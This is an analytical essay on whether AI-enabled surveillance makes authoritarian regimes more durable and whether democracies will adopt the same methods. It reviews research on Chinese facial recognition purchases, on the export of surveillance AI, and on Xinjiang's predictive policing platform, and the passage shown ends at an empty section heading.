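# Authoritarian convergence: how AI could entrench authoritarian rule

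## What the scenario claims, and how authoritarian regimes have ended

Authoritarian convergence is a scenario in which states with very different constitutions come to rule by similar means supported by artificial intelligence (AI), such as cameras that recognise faces, software that ranks people by the trouble they might cause, and filters on what they can read. This makes the states more stable but reduces pluralism and dignity. Nobody has to plan the convergence, because governments can adopt the tools one at a time for ordinary reasons, such as controlling street crime or an epidemic.

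The convergence scenario requires two claims to be true. The durability claim is that AI makes existing autocracies harder to bring down. The adoption claim is that democracies take up the same methods. Either can hold without the other. China's rulers might become almost impossible to remove while Denmark carries on as before, or democracies might gradually adopt constant monitoring while dictators are still overthrown by their own generals.

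Authoritarian rule is government by people whom citizens cannot remove through free and fair competition and who face few independent checks. Totalitarian rule also tries to control private life, belief and association. In *Autocracy*, Anderson, Brownlee and Clarke (2021) object that leading works define autocracy only as the absence of democracy. They propose defining it as "politically exclusive rule", which leaves a third group of regimes that are neither democracies nor autocracies. This group matters for the adoption claim because a democracy that borrows an autocrat's tools may lose some press freedom or judicial independence without becoming an autocracy.

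Pluralism is the existence of parties, media, associations and ways of life that the state does not control. Dignity, in the scenario, means that the state owes a person reasons for its decisions and that the person can contest them. China's pandemic health codes, which sorted people into green, yellow and red, show how this can be lost. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes people who went into quarantine on a red code with no clear explanation and no workable appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Someone living under such a system may be healthy and well off but still unable to get reasons for the state's decisions or contest them.

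Entrenchment is a fall in the chance that a regime will lose power in a given period, say from 5 percent a year to 2 percent. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which a regime could last indefinitely. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaching that point would require several unlikely steps.

### A label with several meanings

"Authoritarian convergence" is a descriptive label with no apparent founding text, and writers use it and related terms for different things. For most of the twentieth century, modernisation theorists used "convergence" for the expectation that economic growth would turn poorer and authoritarian countries into liberal democracies. Ozturk's *Capitalist Disruptions and the Democratic Retreat* describes a "reverse convergence", in which liberal states pick up illiberal habits while illiberal states master markets. He attributes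 this to a crisis of corporate capitalism that includes digital surveillance. Cassani uses "regime convergence" for a pattern from 1990 to 2023, when moves towards hybrid regimes, part democratic and part autocratic, outnumbered moves in other directions. In an article from the business school IMD, the convergence is a blend of state propaganda and the endless personalised entertainment of Western platforms.

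So evidence for one of these does little to support the others. Cassani's count, in particular, includes no information about AI, and most of the years it covers came before AI was much use to police.

### Wright, Harari and Bremmer

Nicholas Wright set out an early version of the durability claim in "How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order" (*Foreign Affairs*, July 2018). He wrote that most political theorists had believed a government must either repress its people and stay poor or free them and grow rich. He argued that AI could let a government avoid this choice. Selective censorship blocks political discussion while letting commercial information through. The state combines tax, medical, bank and location records to predict who might dissent. People who know about the predictions start to censor themselves, which Wright thought was perhaps the most important disciplinary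 mechanism of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. People who repeatedly act out a position also tend to come to believe it. Better data improves central planning too, so the state can keep control without giving up growth.

Wright's argument is most doubtful where it moves from behaviour to belief. Anastasopoulos and Lian draw on the economist Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification, in which citizens feign loyalty and hide their grievances. Monitoring may slowly produce real supporters, as Wright's account implies, but if Kuran is right about the psychology, it leads people to feign support, and the ruler's data overstates his support until they stop pretending. Wright did not think digital authoritarianism was guaranteed to work in the long run. He thought governments would find it plausible enough to try, and that the attempts could last a long time.

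He also rejected the adoption claim. He thought countries would probably take the technology in different directions depending on how strong their traditions of liberty were. His example was Total Information Awareness, an early 2000s programme in which a US defence research agency began to combine citizens' medical, financial and other records. Media and civil liberties groups objected and Congress cut off the money, though it left some workarounds hidden from the public. He thought a visible authoritarian rival might even push democracies to define themselves against it.

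A few months later, in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argued from economics and information, treating democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions over many people and institutions, while dictatorships gather them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody could process so much information in one place, which is one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, could turn this handicap of dictatorship into an advantage because it improves with more data. A government that pools everything about a billion people will train better algorithms than one that respects privacy and holds partial records on a million.

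This argument depends on the central database being accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that data in a dictatorship is political capital. Local officials hide incidents when the central government wants stability and inflate threats when it wants vigilance, and vendors overstate how well their products work. Faster processing doesn't correct these distortions, and it may make bad figures look authoritative. Harari's case is stronger for medical research than for politics, because nobody has much reason to falsify a genome, while nearly everyone has a reason to misstate their political opinions.

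Harari also leans towards the adoption claim. He notes that several democracies were building their own surveillance systems, and he imagines countries that keep the appearance of free voting while the public loses actual control.

Bremmer (2025), in *Can democracy survive AI?*, gives the fullest statement of both claims together. Ian Bremmer founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and his essay revises a graph he drew two decades earlier. The vertical axis is a country's stability, which Bremmer (2006), in *The J Curve*, defined as its leaders' capacity and willingness to carry out their stated policies when a shock hits. The horizontal axis is openness, meaning how freely people, goods and ideas move inside the country and across its borders. Closed states such as North Korea are on the left and are fairly stable. As a closed country opens, stability falls steeply to a low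 point, then climbs slowly towards the United States, France and Japan on the right, so the line looks like a slanted J. The left side is steeper because a ruler can close a country in days with martial law, while courts and civic institutions take far longer to build.

In his 2025 essay, Bremmer argues that technology changes the shape of this curve. The early internet favoured citizens and open systems, but the data economy that followed favours whoever holds the largest datasets. He expects the J to flatten into a shallow U as AI spreads, with both tightly closed and very open societies becoming more fragile. Later, once a few actors control the best models, the curve could become an inverted J on which closed systems are the stable ones. China would then use its data and existing surveillance for harsher repression, the United States would drift into rule by a small group of technology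 magnates, and both would be "similarly centralised". He thinks decentralised open-source models could prevent this, and mentions Taiwanese developers who are building one for civic use on top of a Chinese model.

The curve illustrates an argument, and Bremmer did not fit it to data in the essay. The flip from U to inverted J is a conjecture about who will control the best models. His earlier use of the graph is also a reason for some caution. In 2006 he expected that opening would probably destabilise China's political system, and he told Stewart (2006), in *Devin Stewart Interviews Ian Bremmer*, that the pressures would become untenable. The Communist Party is still in power twenty years later. This could support the revised curve, or it could be a sign that the graph is easier to redraw than to test. Another IMD article, from 2026, already proposes replacing it with an "L Curve" on which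 a state's stability depends on its command of AI.

The durability claim is also disputed. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because they rule by threat, which doesn't work on autonomous programs, and because automation will leave more citizens redundant and disaffected. Harari, by contrast, had assumed that AI "will probably always obey its human masters", and much of the durability claim depends on which view is right.

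The usual argument for the adoption claim is about incentives. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) observed that governments, "and not just authoritarian ones", take an interest whenever information becomes plentiful and easy to analyse. It found no evidence, however, that any other government had matched China's level of AI surveillance. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a journal's special issue, explains that the ability to predict and shape behaviour helps anyone who wants to win or keep power, whether in an election or in a one-party state. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across regimes and concludes that the features which enable authoritarian practice, such as centralised data and gaps in oversight, do not correspond neatly to regime type.

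Political systems can share features without governing in the same way. Two police forces can buy the same camera, but if one needs a warrant and must answer to a court and a hostile newspaper, pluralism and dignity may survive. Establishing the adoption claim therefore requires showing that those checks weaken too.

### How dictators have lost office

The durability claim is about how likely a regime is to fall, so it helps to know how dictators have fallen so far. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik (2012) separates two problems that every dictator has to solve: controlling the masses and sharing power with the elites who help him rule. Svolik counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means in the decades after the Second World War, excluding those who died of natural causes or stepped down under their regimes' rules.

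| Route out of office | Leaders | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The public drove out about one in five of these leaders, and people inside the government removed about two in three. Suppose each kind of removal happens at a steady rate, and perfect surveillance of the public prevents uprisings and pressure to democratise without affecting the other kinds. The overall rate of removal would then fall by a fifth, and a dictator's average wait before removal would grow by about a quarter. Preventing only coups would triple the wait, so a ruler who wants to stay in power would gain more from preventing coups than from watching the public.

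The ruler can watch his generals and ministers with the same tools. But someone has to run the tools, and that person becomes a member of the elite with unusually good information. In October 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at dinner.

Three findings complicate the count. The first is that a leader's fall often doesn't end the regime. After Park's death, another general seized power within weeks. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Frantz (2014) collected data on regime collapses and found that using leader changes as a proxy understates the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent. Many of the coups Svolik counted therefore replaced the leader but left authoritarian rule in place.

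Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, written after the Arab Spring, that coups have accounted for a smaller share of exits since the end of the Cold War and protests for a larger one. This is partly because military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 percent when they wrote. Surveillance of the public is therefore more useful to today's autocrats than a count of exits since the 1940s would suggest.

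The routes are also not independent. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue that protest threatens a leader directly, because citizens who stop complying make a country harder to govern, and indirectly, because it raises the risk that members of the ruling coalition will desert the leader. A general who would not otherwise attempt a coup may do so during a mass protest. A state that prevents protest therefore also removes some of the occasions for coups. My arithmetic above treats the routes as separate, so it underestimates how much a regime gains from watching the public.

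### Five conditions for lasting rule

If these are the ways authoritarian regimes end, a regime that wants to last has to block them, which implies five conditions. Not every durable autocracy has met all five, but they help in assessing what a given AI system would contribute to a regime's survival.

**Early detection of opposition** helps a regime counter both uprisings and plots. A regime that can identify people before they organise can turn to preventive repression, which means acting against people for what officials predict they will do, before any protest or offence. The Stasi is the standard example. By 1989 it had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, and for decades it broke up opposition groups while they were still small. Yet it did not save the regime. The authorities knew in advance about a march in Leipzig on 9 October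 1989, but when about 70,000 people marched, the forces waiting in the side streets did not shoot.

A regime therefore also needs **obedient enforcement**. Coups are by definition failures of obedience, and uprisings usually succeed only when soldiers or police refuse orders. In the Philippines in February 1986, the defence minister and the deputy chief of staff broke with Ferdinand Marcos. Crowds surrounded their camps to protect them, and the troops Marcos sent would not fire on civilians. He left the country within four days. Elite defection and mass protest were part of the same event, as the work of Gleditsch and colleagues would suggest.

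Strikes, tax refusal and emigration hurt a government that depends on its citizens' work, and much of the pressure to democratise in Svolik's table comes from them. **Revenue without citizens' cooperation** removes that source of pressure. In Bremmer's 2006 account, money moves the entire curve relating stability to openness up or down, so a fall in the oil price from $65 or $70 to $15 would lower Saudi Arabia's stability at every level of openness. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced roughly $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and jobs. Oil revenue let him spend money to calm citizens without first taxing them.

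The table leaves out some routes, above all natural death, which is why entrenchment requires **survival of succession and error**. Franco ruled Spain from the 1930s until he died in November 1975. An assassin's bomb had killed his prime minister and likely political heir two years earlier, and the king he had chosen as head of state turned out to favour reform. Spaniards voted in free elections nineteen months later. Large mistakes do similar damage, and a ruler whose officials are afraid to bring him bad news is more likely to make them.

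The last condition is **no effective outside rival**. Foreign intervention is the rarest exit in the table, but domestic control offers little protection against it. Idi Amin's security services killed very large numbers of Ugandans and kept him in power for eight years. In 1979, after his troops had invaded Tanzania, the Tanzanian army drove him out in a few months. A rival can also threaten a regime without sending an army. Bremmer argued in 2006 that North Korea's leadership depends on isolation, because contact with the outside would loosen its hold. The adoption claim supports the durability claim here, because if democracies come to govern by the same methods, people in an autocracy have less to compare their own government with, and foreign governments have less standing to object.

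## Facial recognition in China: its effect on protest and its export

Of the five conditions, early detection of opposition is the one AI most obviously helps a government meet. Facial recognition software compares a face on video with a database of known faces, so police can identify who attended a protest after it has ended, or follow a suspect from one camera to the next. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether police in China buy the software in response to unrest, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether they help the firms that sell it. If all three are true, the regime and the industry strengthen each other.

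Their record of unrest comes from GDELT, a database whose software extracts events from news reports around the world. The record covers 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, made up of protests, demands (for a change of policy, for example) and threats (such as a threat to boycott something). Going by the paper's averages, only about a quarter of the events are protests.

The data on purchases come from a Ministry of Finance database of 2,997,105 government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. Beraja and colleagues matched these to a list of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. In one contract, from August 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. To measure the firms' output, Beraja and colleagues counted the software products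 that firms must register with the industry ministry. They used a neural network to classify each product as government or commercial from its description. Its median accuracy at identifying the customer was 72 percent, so the split between government and commercial software is less reliable than the totals.

### Police buy after unrest

When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between province and county) rises by one standard deviation, its public security agencies sign about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition contracts in the following quarter. Purchases barely rise before the unrest, jump in the quarter after it and then fall back. The agencies also buy about 0.4 standard deviations more high-resolution cameras, which suggests they mean to use the software and aren't only buying it to impress their superiors.

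A correlation like this could arise without unrest causing the purchases. A fast-growing city may have both more disputes over land and wages and more money for police equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest that happened for reasons unrelated to a prefecture's politics or budget. A storm can keep people at home or make it harder to move police around, and local governments don't control when it comes.

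They took 18 daily weather measures and combined them with each other and with a marker for whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day. LASSO, a statistical procedure that discards weak predictors, picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere was among the strongest predictors. They then replaced the actual number of events in each prefecture with the number these combinations predicted. Purchases still followed, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

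This method works only if the weather affects purchases solely through unrest. Bad weather could also reduce local incomes and tax revenue, but the result hardly changes when the economists control for both. The size of the effect is less certain. The procedure splits the data at random, and when the economists repeated it with 100 different random splits, the median estimate was 0.24 standard deviations. Unrest probably causes purchases, but the true effect is more likely to be near 0.24 than 0.38.

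### Whether the software reduces unrest

It is harder to tell whether the purchases work, because police buy most where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make the software look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether the same weather produces less unrest in prefectures whose police already own more of the software. Without its control variables, their first estimate is:

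Unrest = 0.918 × W − 0.008 × A − 0.227 × (W × A)

W is how conducive the weather is to unrest, and A is the amount of facial recognition software the police had bought by the previous quarter. W, A and unrest are all measured in standard deviations from their averages. In a prefecture with an average amount of software (A = 0), weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest than usual raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the amount of software is one standard deviation above average (A = 1), the same weather raises unrest by 0.69, so the extra software removes about a quarter of the weather's effect.

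This result measures how strongly a prefecture reacts to one kind of trigger, and doesn't show that facial recognition cuts total protest by a quarter. When the weather is average (W = 0), an extra standard deviation of software changes unrest by only 0.008 standard deviations, and because W averages zero, the equation implies almost no difference over the whole period. That small figure isn't a fair test of the software either, since police buy it in restive places, so the effect on total unrest remains an open question. The estimated effect on the reaction to the trigger is also imprecise. It narrowly misses the 5 percent threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions in the paper and passes it in the other two, including the one with all the controls.

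The economists' further checks make the result more credible. Hospitals, schools and state banks also buy AI, but their purchases don't clearly change how much the weather affects protest in a prefecture, so the explanation is probably not that modern or well-run places are calmer. A history of unrest has no clear effect either. Where police own both the software and many cameras, the weather's effect falls by more than half, but cameras alone have no measurable effect. This is what one would expect if the software works by identifying people in the video.

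A harder problem is that GDELT counts only reported events. If heavy surveillance also frightens witnesses and local journalists, recorded unrest would fall even if actual unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, that their counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. These points are fairly convincing about censorship by the central government. They are less convincing about underreporting in the places that bought the most software, because frightened witnesses would talk to neither GDELT's sources nor Radio Free Asia.

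The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. These make up almost 40 percent of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so the analysis provides little evidence about the region where the state went furthest and combined such tools with a predictive policing platform.

The study can't determine how the software reduces unrest. Police may arrest organisers, or people may stay at home because they expect the cameras to recognise them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who interviewed security officials in many countries, thinks the second explanation accounts for part of the effect. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) reports that Feldstein found agencies often describe their systems as more powerful than they are, and that the systems often don't work as advertised because departments don't share data. A government's reputation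 for seeing everything can still deter people, at least for a while. But that deterrence could disappear quickly if a large protest went unpunished, as one did in Leipzig in 1989.

### What police contracts do for the industry

Writers on autocracy have long argued that it holds back innovation, because people invest less in new ideas when a ruler can seize the proceeds. If so, a regime that relies on advanced technology to survive should eventually fall behind. Beraja and colleagues argue that facial recognition is different because firms need data that the state holds. Police have huge amounts of video linked to people's identities, and a firm that trains its software on this video for a police contract can use what it learns in products for shops and offices.

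The researchers followed firms that won a first contract from public security agencies in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these products were commercial. Before the contract, the firms had not been growing faster than others.

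Winning any government contract at a tense time might help a firm, through money or political connections. To isolate the effect of police work, the economists compared the police contractors with firms that won their first contracts from non-police bodies in equally restive prefectures. The police contractors still produced nearly ten more products. After adjusting for firm size and contract value, the gap shrinks to four and is no longer statistically significant. The economists object that this adjustment removes too much, since a large contract is one way police demand helps a firm. When they use the weather to identify restive prefectures, the adjusted gap is again about four products and is statistically significant. It seems safe to conclude that police contracts help these firms, but it is less certain that they do so mainly through data.

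Firms with police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than the comparison firms. This is a large difference, because only about 1 percent of firms with such contracts exported.

These findings don't show that dictatorship is good for technology in general. The paper acknowledges that the new products are mostly modest additions to existing software, and the economists could not check whether the growth of facial recognition took talent away from other fields. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja notes that the findings don't contradict earlier research linking democratic institutions to faster growth. But they do undermine the hope that China's surveillance industry will stagnate because it serves an autocrat.

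### From fewer protests to a longer-lived regime

The title *AI-tocracy* refers to a situation in which innovation continues and the regime is entrenched. The evidence for innovation is much more direct than the evidence for entrenchment. Few of the 9,267 events could have threatened the Communist Party, and most of the buyers were local agencies dealing with local trouble. Beraja and colleagues write that they do not attribute China's political stability primarily to AI.

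A rough estimate based on figures in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) suggests that a weaker reaction to triggers would lengthen a regime's life only modestly. From 1946 to 2000, coups brought down about a third of the autocratic regimes that fell, and protests 16 percent. From 2001 to 2017, coups accounted for only 9 percent and protests for 23 percent. If facial recognition prevented a quarter of the collapses that protests would have caused, which is a generous assumption, the overall risk of collapse would fall by about 6 percent, for example from 5 percent a year to 4.7 percent. Elections ended about as many regimes as protests did in the later period, often during protest campaigns. If facial recognition prevented a quarter of those collapses as well, the risk would fall to about 4.4 percent a year.

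Frantz and colleagues looked for an effect on durability directly, across many countries. Their index of digital repression combines six expert ratings of what governments do in practice:

- censoring social media
- monitoring social media
- shutting down social media
- filtering the internet
- shutting down the internet
- running social media platforms that the state controls

The study compared each dictatorship with itself over time. It used the previous year's repression to predict protest, so that a government's reaction to a protest would not be mistaken for its cause. It also adjusted for population, the leader's time in office and the state's technical capacity. More digital repression was associated with a lower risk of protest. It was also associated with longer-lasting regimes, but that association was fairly small and not statistically significant.

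That second result is weak evidence in either direction. A fall from 5 percent a year to 4.7 would be almost impossible to detect in 17 years of data on fewer than a hundred regimes. The index also has no rating for cameras or facial recognition, so the study is mostly about control of the internet. Even so, the ranking is a useful warning against assuming that a high score means a regime is safe from protest. Tunisia under Ben Ali has the third-highest average score, after North Korea and Turkmenistan, yet protesters overthrew him in 2011. Iran also scores high, and it had protests every year from 2000 onwards.

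Frantz and colleagues use Cambodia to illustrate how repression can succeed. After a fraudulent election in 2013, the government blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafes in one province, set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for criticism and took legal powers over telecoms firms. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one by 2017. But the government also used brute force on the protesters, so we can't tell from Cambodia alone how much the digital measures contributed.

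Researchers disagree about whether the technology replaces violence. In Olvera's article, Beraja suggests that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because they can discourage unrest before it starts. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) similarly argues that digital tools help such regimes largely by stopping opposition groups from growing, and that this preventive repression usually involves less violent tactics. But Frantz and colleagues found that, across countries, digital repression goes together with more torture and imprisonment. Both could be right, since surveillance may reduce street battles while giving the police more names to arrest. The Chinese study can't settle this because it counts contracts and events and has no data on arrests.

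It does have data on police staffing, which is relevant to the condition of obedient enforcement. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This makes the police less dependent on patrol officers who might sympathise with protesters, because analysts who never meet the protesters do more of the work. But somebody still has to make the arrests, and only hiring fell, so the existing force remained.

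Preventing local protest may also harm the central government. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen has argued that news of local unrest helps leaders in Beijing learn which local officials are failing. If those officials can use cameras to keep their districts quiet, the leaders lose some of this information and may not discover problems until they are large. The software would then help the regime detect unrest but make it less able to survive its own errors. The evidence from 2014 to 2020 can't show which effect is greater over decades.

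The study also cannot show how later technology performs. Its contracts end in 2019, before large language models and before cities had connected as many cameras and databases as they have now. Newer systems may be better at finding organisers, but protesters have also had years to learn about masks and burner phones. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests spread despite surveillance on a scale that no other country matched, although the Party stayed in power.

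### Who buys the technology abroad

Most governments could not build a surveillance system like China's, but they can buy parts of it. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same four economists started with the sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report, then searched company websites and news reports for more sales. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136 countries. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. Among the hundred largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

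The averages for those hundred economies show who the customers were.

| Average number of deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Strong democracies (48 countries) | Weak democracies and autocracies (52 countries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much in total. They are richer and buy more of most advanced goods, so Beraja and colleagues compare trade in surveillance AI with trade in other frontier technologies, such as robots and genomic equipment. Relative to those technologies, weak democracies and autocracies are about 3 percentage points more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI from a given country. When the seller is China, the gap is 22 percentage points. No other frontier technology that China exports shows a similar gap. For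 American exports of surveillance AI, the estimate is close to zero.

The American figure may be too low because the data come largely from sellers' announcements, and US firms have more reason than Chinese ones to keep quiet about a sale to a dictator. Beraja and colleagues point out that firms do publicise such deals, including an American sale to Kuwait. They also get similar results when they leave the United States out of the comparison between China and other exporters, so their conclusion about China doesn't depend on the American data. The American figure could still be missing sales that were never announced.

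Weak democracies and autocracies buy more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, the same pattern the economists found among Chinese police departments. These countries' purchases were not already rising before the unrest. They don't buy more of China's other frontier technologies in those years, and strong democracies don't buy more surveillance AI in response to unrest. However, the study's definition of unrest is much looser than the one in *AI-tocracy*. It covers 12 of GDELT's 20 types of event, including investigations, sanctions and expressions of disapproval, which together account for over 18 million events worldwide. A year of "unrest" may therefore have involved bitter argument in parliament rather than mass protest.

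More recent reporting suggests that China is one of several suppliers of surveillance technology. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes governments that both buy and sell it. Russia sells surveillance software to other authoritarian states, but up to 80 percent of the cameras used in Russia in 2024 were Chinese products under Russian brand names. Iran has bought from both countries. The article cites a February 2026 finding by the free-speech organisation Article 19 that Iran's internet controls rely heavily on Chinese technology, and an investigation by Le Monde and Forbidden Stories that found Iran had acquired FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system. Chinese companies also take part in 11 "smart city" projects in the United Arab Emirates and seven in Saudi Arabia.

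Companies in countries allied with the West also sell to autocracies. Frantz and colleagues cite reports that private Israeli firms sold spying software to governments including Angola, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. Global Voices reports that Russian developers use open Western software and chips bought through unofficial channels to work on AI for drones and encryption. These news reports cover particular deals and can't establish market shares, but they make it seem less likely that any one country could end the trade by refusing to sell.

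This market lets a regime acquire surveillance tools without first building a technology industry or a large secret police. Frantz and colleagues point out that most dictatorships could never organise spying on the Stasi's scale, but a government can now buy the equipment and train a small group of officials to run it. It then depends on a foreign supplier for repairs, updates and perhaps the safety of its own data. Russia, for example, relies on Chinese cameras, which gives Beijing some influence over a partner that is a major military power.

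### Whether the buyers were repressive already

The economists describe their results as evidence that China "may be exporting its surveillance state". That would be true in the full sense only if buying the technology made a country more repressive. In their data, purchases from China during unrest coincide with a decline in the quality of a country's political institutions, which they measure by features of its elections such as harassment of the opposition and bias in the media. This could be because cameras help a president to weaken the opposition, or because a president who has already decided to weaken it orders cameras along with new laws and more police. Olvera concludes that it's impossible to tell which from the statistics alone.

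Other evidence suggests that most buyers were already repressive or becoming so. In *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age*, Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg argue that regimes that are more repressive offline get a larger share of the foreign investment in their internet infrastructure from other autocracies, and that these investors do less than others to prevent a regime from using the internet for repression. On this account, the regime already intends to repress, and its choice of partner makes that easier. Huawei's customers fit this pattern. According to Olvera, more than 70 percent of its "safe city" agreements between 2009 and 2018 involved countries that Freedom House rated on average as "partly free" or "not free".

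Technology also doesn't determine how a government behaves. Daminov, who studied 83 non-democratic regimes, begins by noting that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some much less developed ones use it heavily. In Frantz and colleagues' data, Eritrea and Tajikistan repress more than their technical capacity would suggest, because shutting down the internet requires little skill.

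If Chinese technology spread Chinese methods of government, countries that bought it from China should have moved further towards autocracy than countries that bought from the United States. But Olvera reports from Beraja's data that weak democracies moved towards autocracy whichever of the two sold them the technology. The supplier's political system therefore seems to matter less than the buyer's. Surveillance AI from any source may still speed up a decline that has already begun, and governments with few checks on their power would have the most to gain from it.

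In strong democracies, Beraja and colleagues found no decline in the quality of elections after purchases of Chinese surveillance AI. They suggest that the trade may cause countries to diverge, with strong democracies staying as they are while others become more autocratic. This is evidence against the simplest version of the adoption claim, in which the technology itself makes a democracy govern like China. However, their index covers only elections. A country can hold fair elections while its police track people who cannot discover or contest the tracking, and the index would not measure that loss of dignity.

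## Predictive policing in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, the government tried to act before unrest broke out, whereas the police departments in Beraja and colleagues' study tended to buy facial recognition afterward. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region. In 2009 Uyghur rioters in its capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The government began a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" in 2014. After Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, officials detained an estimated one million people in "political education" camps, many for things that are not crimes under Chinese law.

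A police data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) helped officials choose whom to investigate and detain. CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it through a subsidiary. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 Human Rights Watch report, provides the basic description of the system. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they could see what officials were instructed to do through the app, but not how the central system produced its lists of people to investigate.

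### How a flag reached an officer

The platform tied its records to each person's national identity number. Some of the data came from machines, including street cameras, electricity meters, checkpoints and devices that log the identifying codes of nearby phones. Drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, and the platform apparently received those records too. Officials typed in the rest during home visits or after stopping people in the street. The app had fields for a person's height, blood type, car colour, bank account and political affiliation, and for whether they used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, such as WhatsApp.

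As far as Human Rights Watch could tell, much of the flagging followed simple rules of the form "if A, then B". For example, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, an official had to find out why. Other triggers included a phone that had dropped off the network, a trip abroad that lasted "too long", unusually high electricity use, and having a relative who had just got a new phone number. Few of these have any clear connection to violence.

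The platform sent each flag to an official's phone as an "investigative mission". If the flag concerned electricity use, the message gave the dates and the meter reading. The official questioned the person and picked an explanation from a menu: the person had bought new appliances, was renovating, was a farmer, owned tools with no reasonable domestic use, or could not explain the electricity use. The official then recorded whether the police should investigate further.

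The process was faster at checkpoints. Equipment compared a person's face, identity card or phone with the platform's lists, and the app told officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after police released him from a detention centre, then set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that they updated the list every day and that it would be best to stay at home.

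The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained four secret police bulletins from June 2017 that show how often a flag led to detention. In one week that month, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious persons" in part of southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested another 706, so two thirds of the people on the list were detained almost at once. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, officials put a further 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were "temporarily unable" to detain 5,508. A November 2017 manual for the camps set a minimum stay of one year, although some former detainees say they got out sooner.

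The reasons for detention could be slight. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, all apparently flagged by the platform. Officials detained one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, the woman's sister answered. Other entries give reasons such as "generally acting suspiciously" or being born after the 1980s. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10 percent of the people on the list, and did not accuse these people of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of something a relative had done.

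A second leaked file, from Karakax county, covers 311 people with relatives abroad who had not returned. *The Karakax List* finds that all 311 had spent time in a camp. The file confirms that having such relatives could count against a person, but it can't show what share of these families the authorities detained, because it covers only people they had already interned.

The police and other officials made these decisions without involving a court or prosecutor, and detainees had no lawyer or hearing. One man on the Aksu list was sent to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated". Nobody can disprove such a charge. The loss of dignity is much greater than under the health codes, which were at least supposed to track something a test could check.

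### How much the software decided

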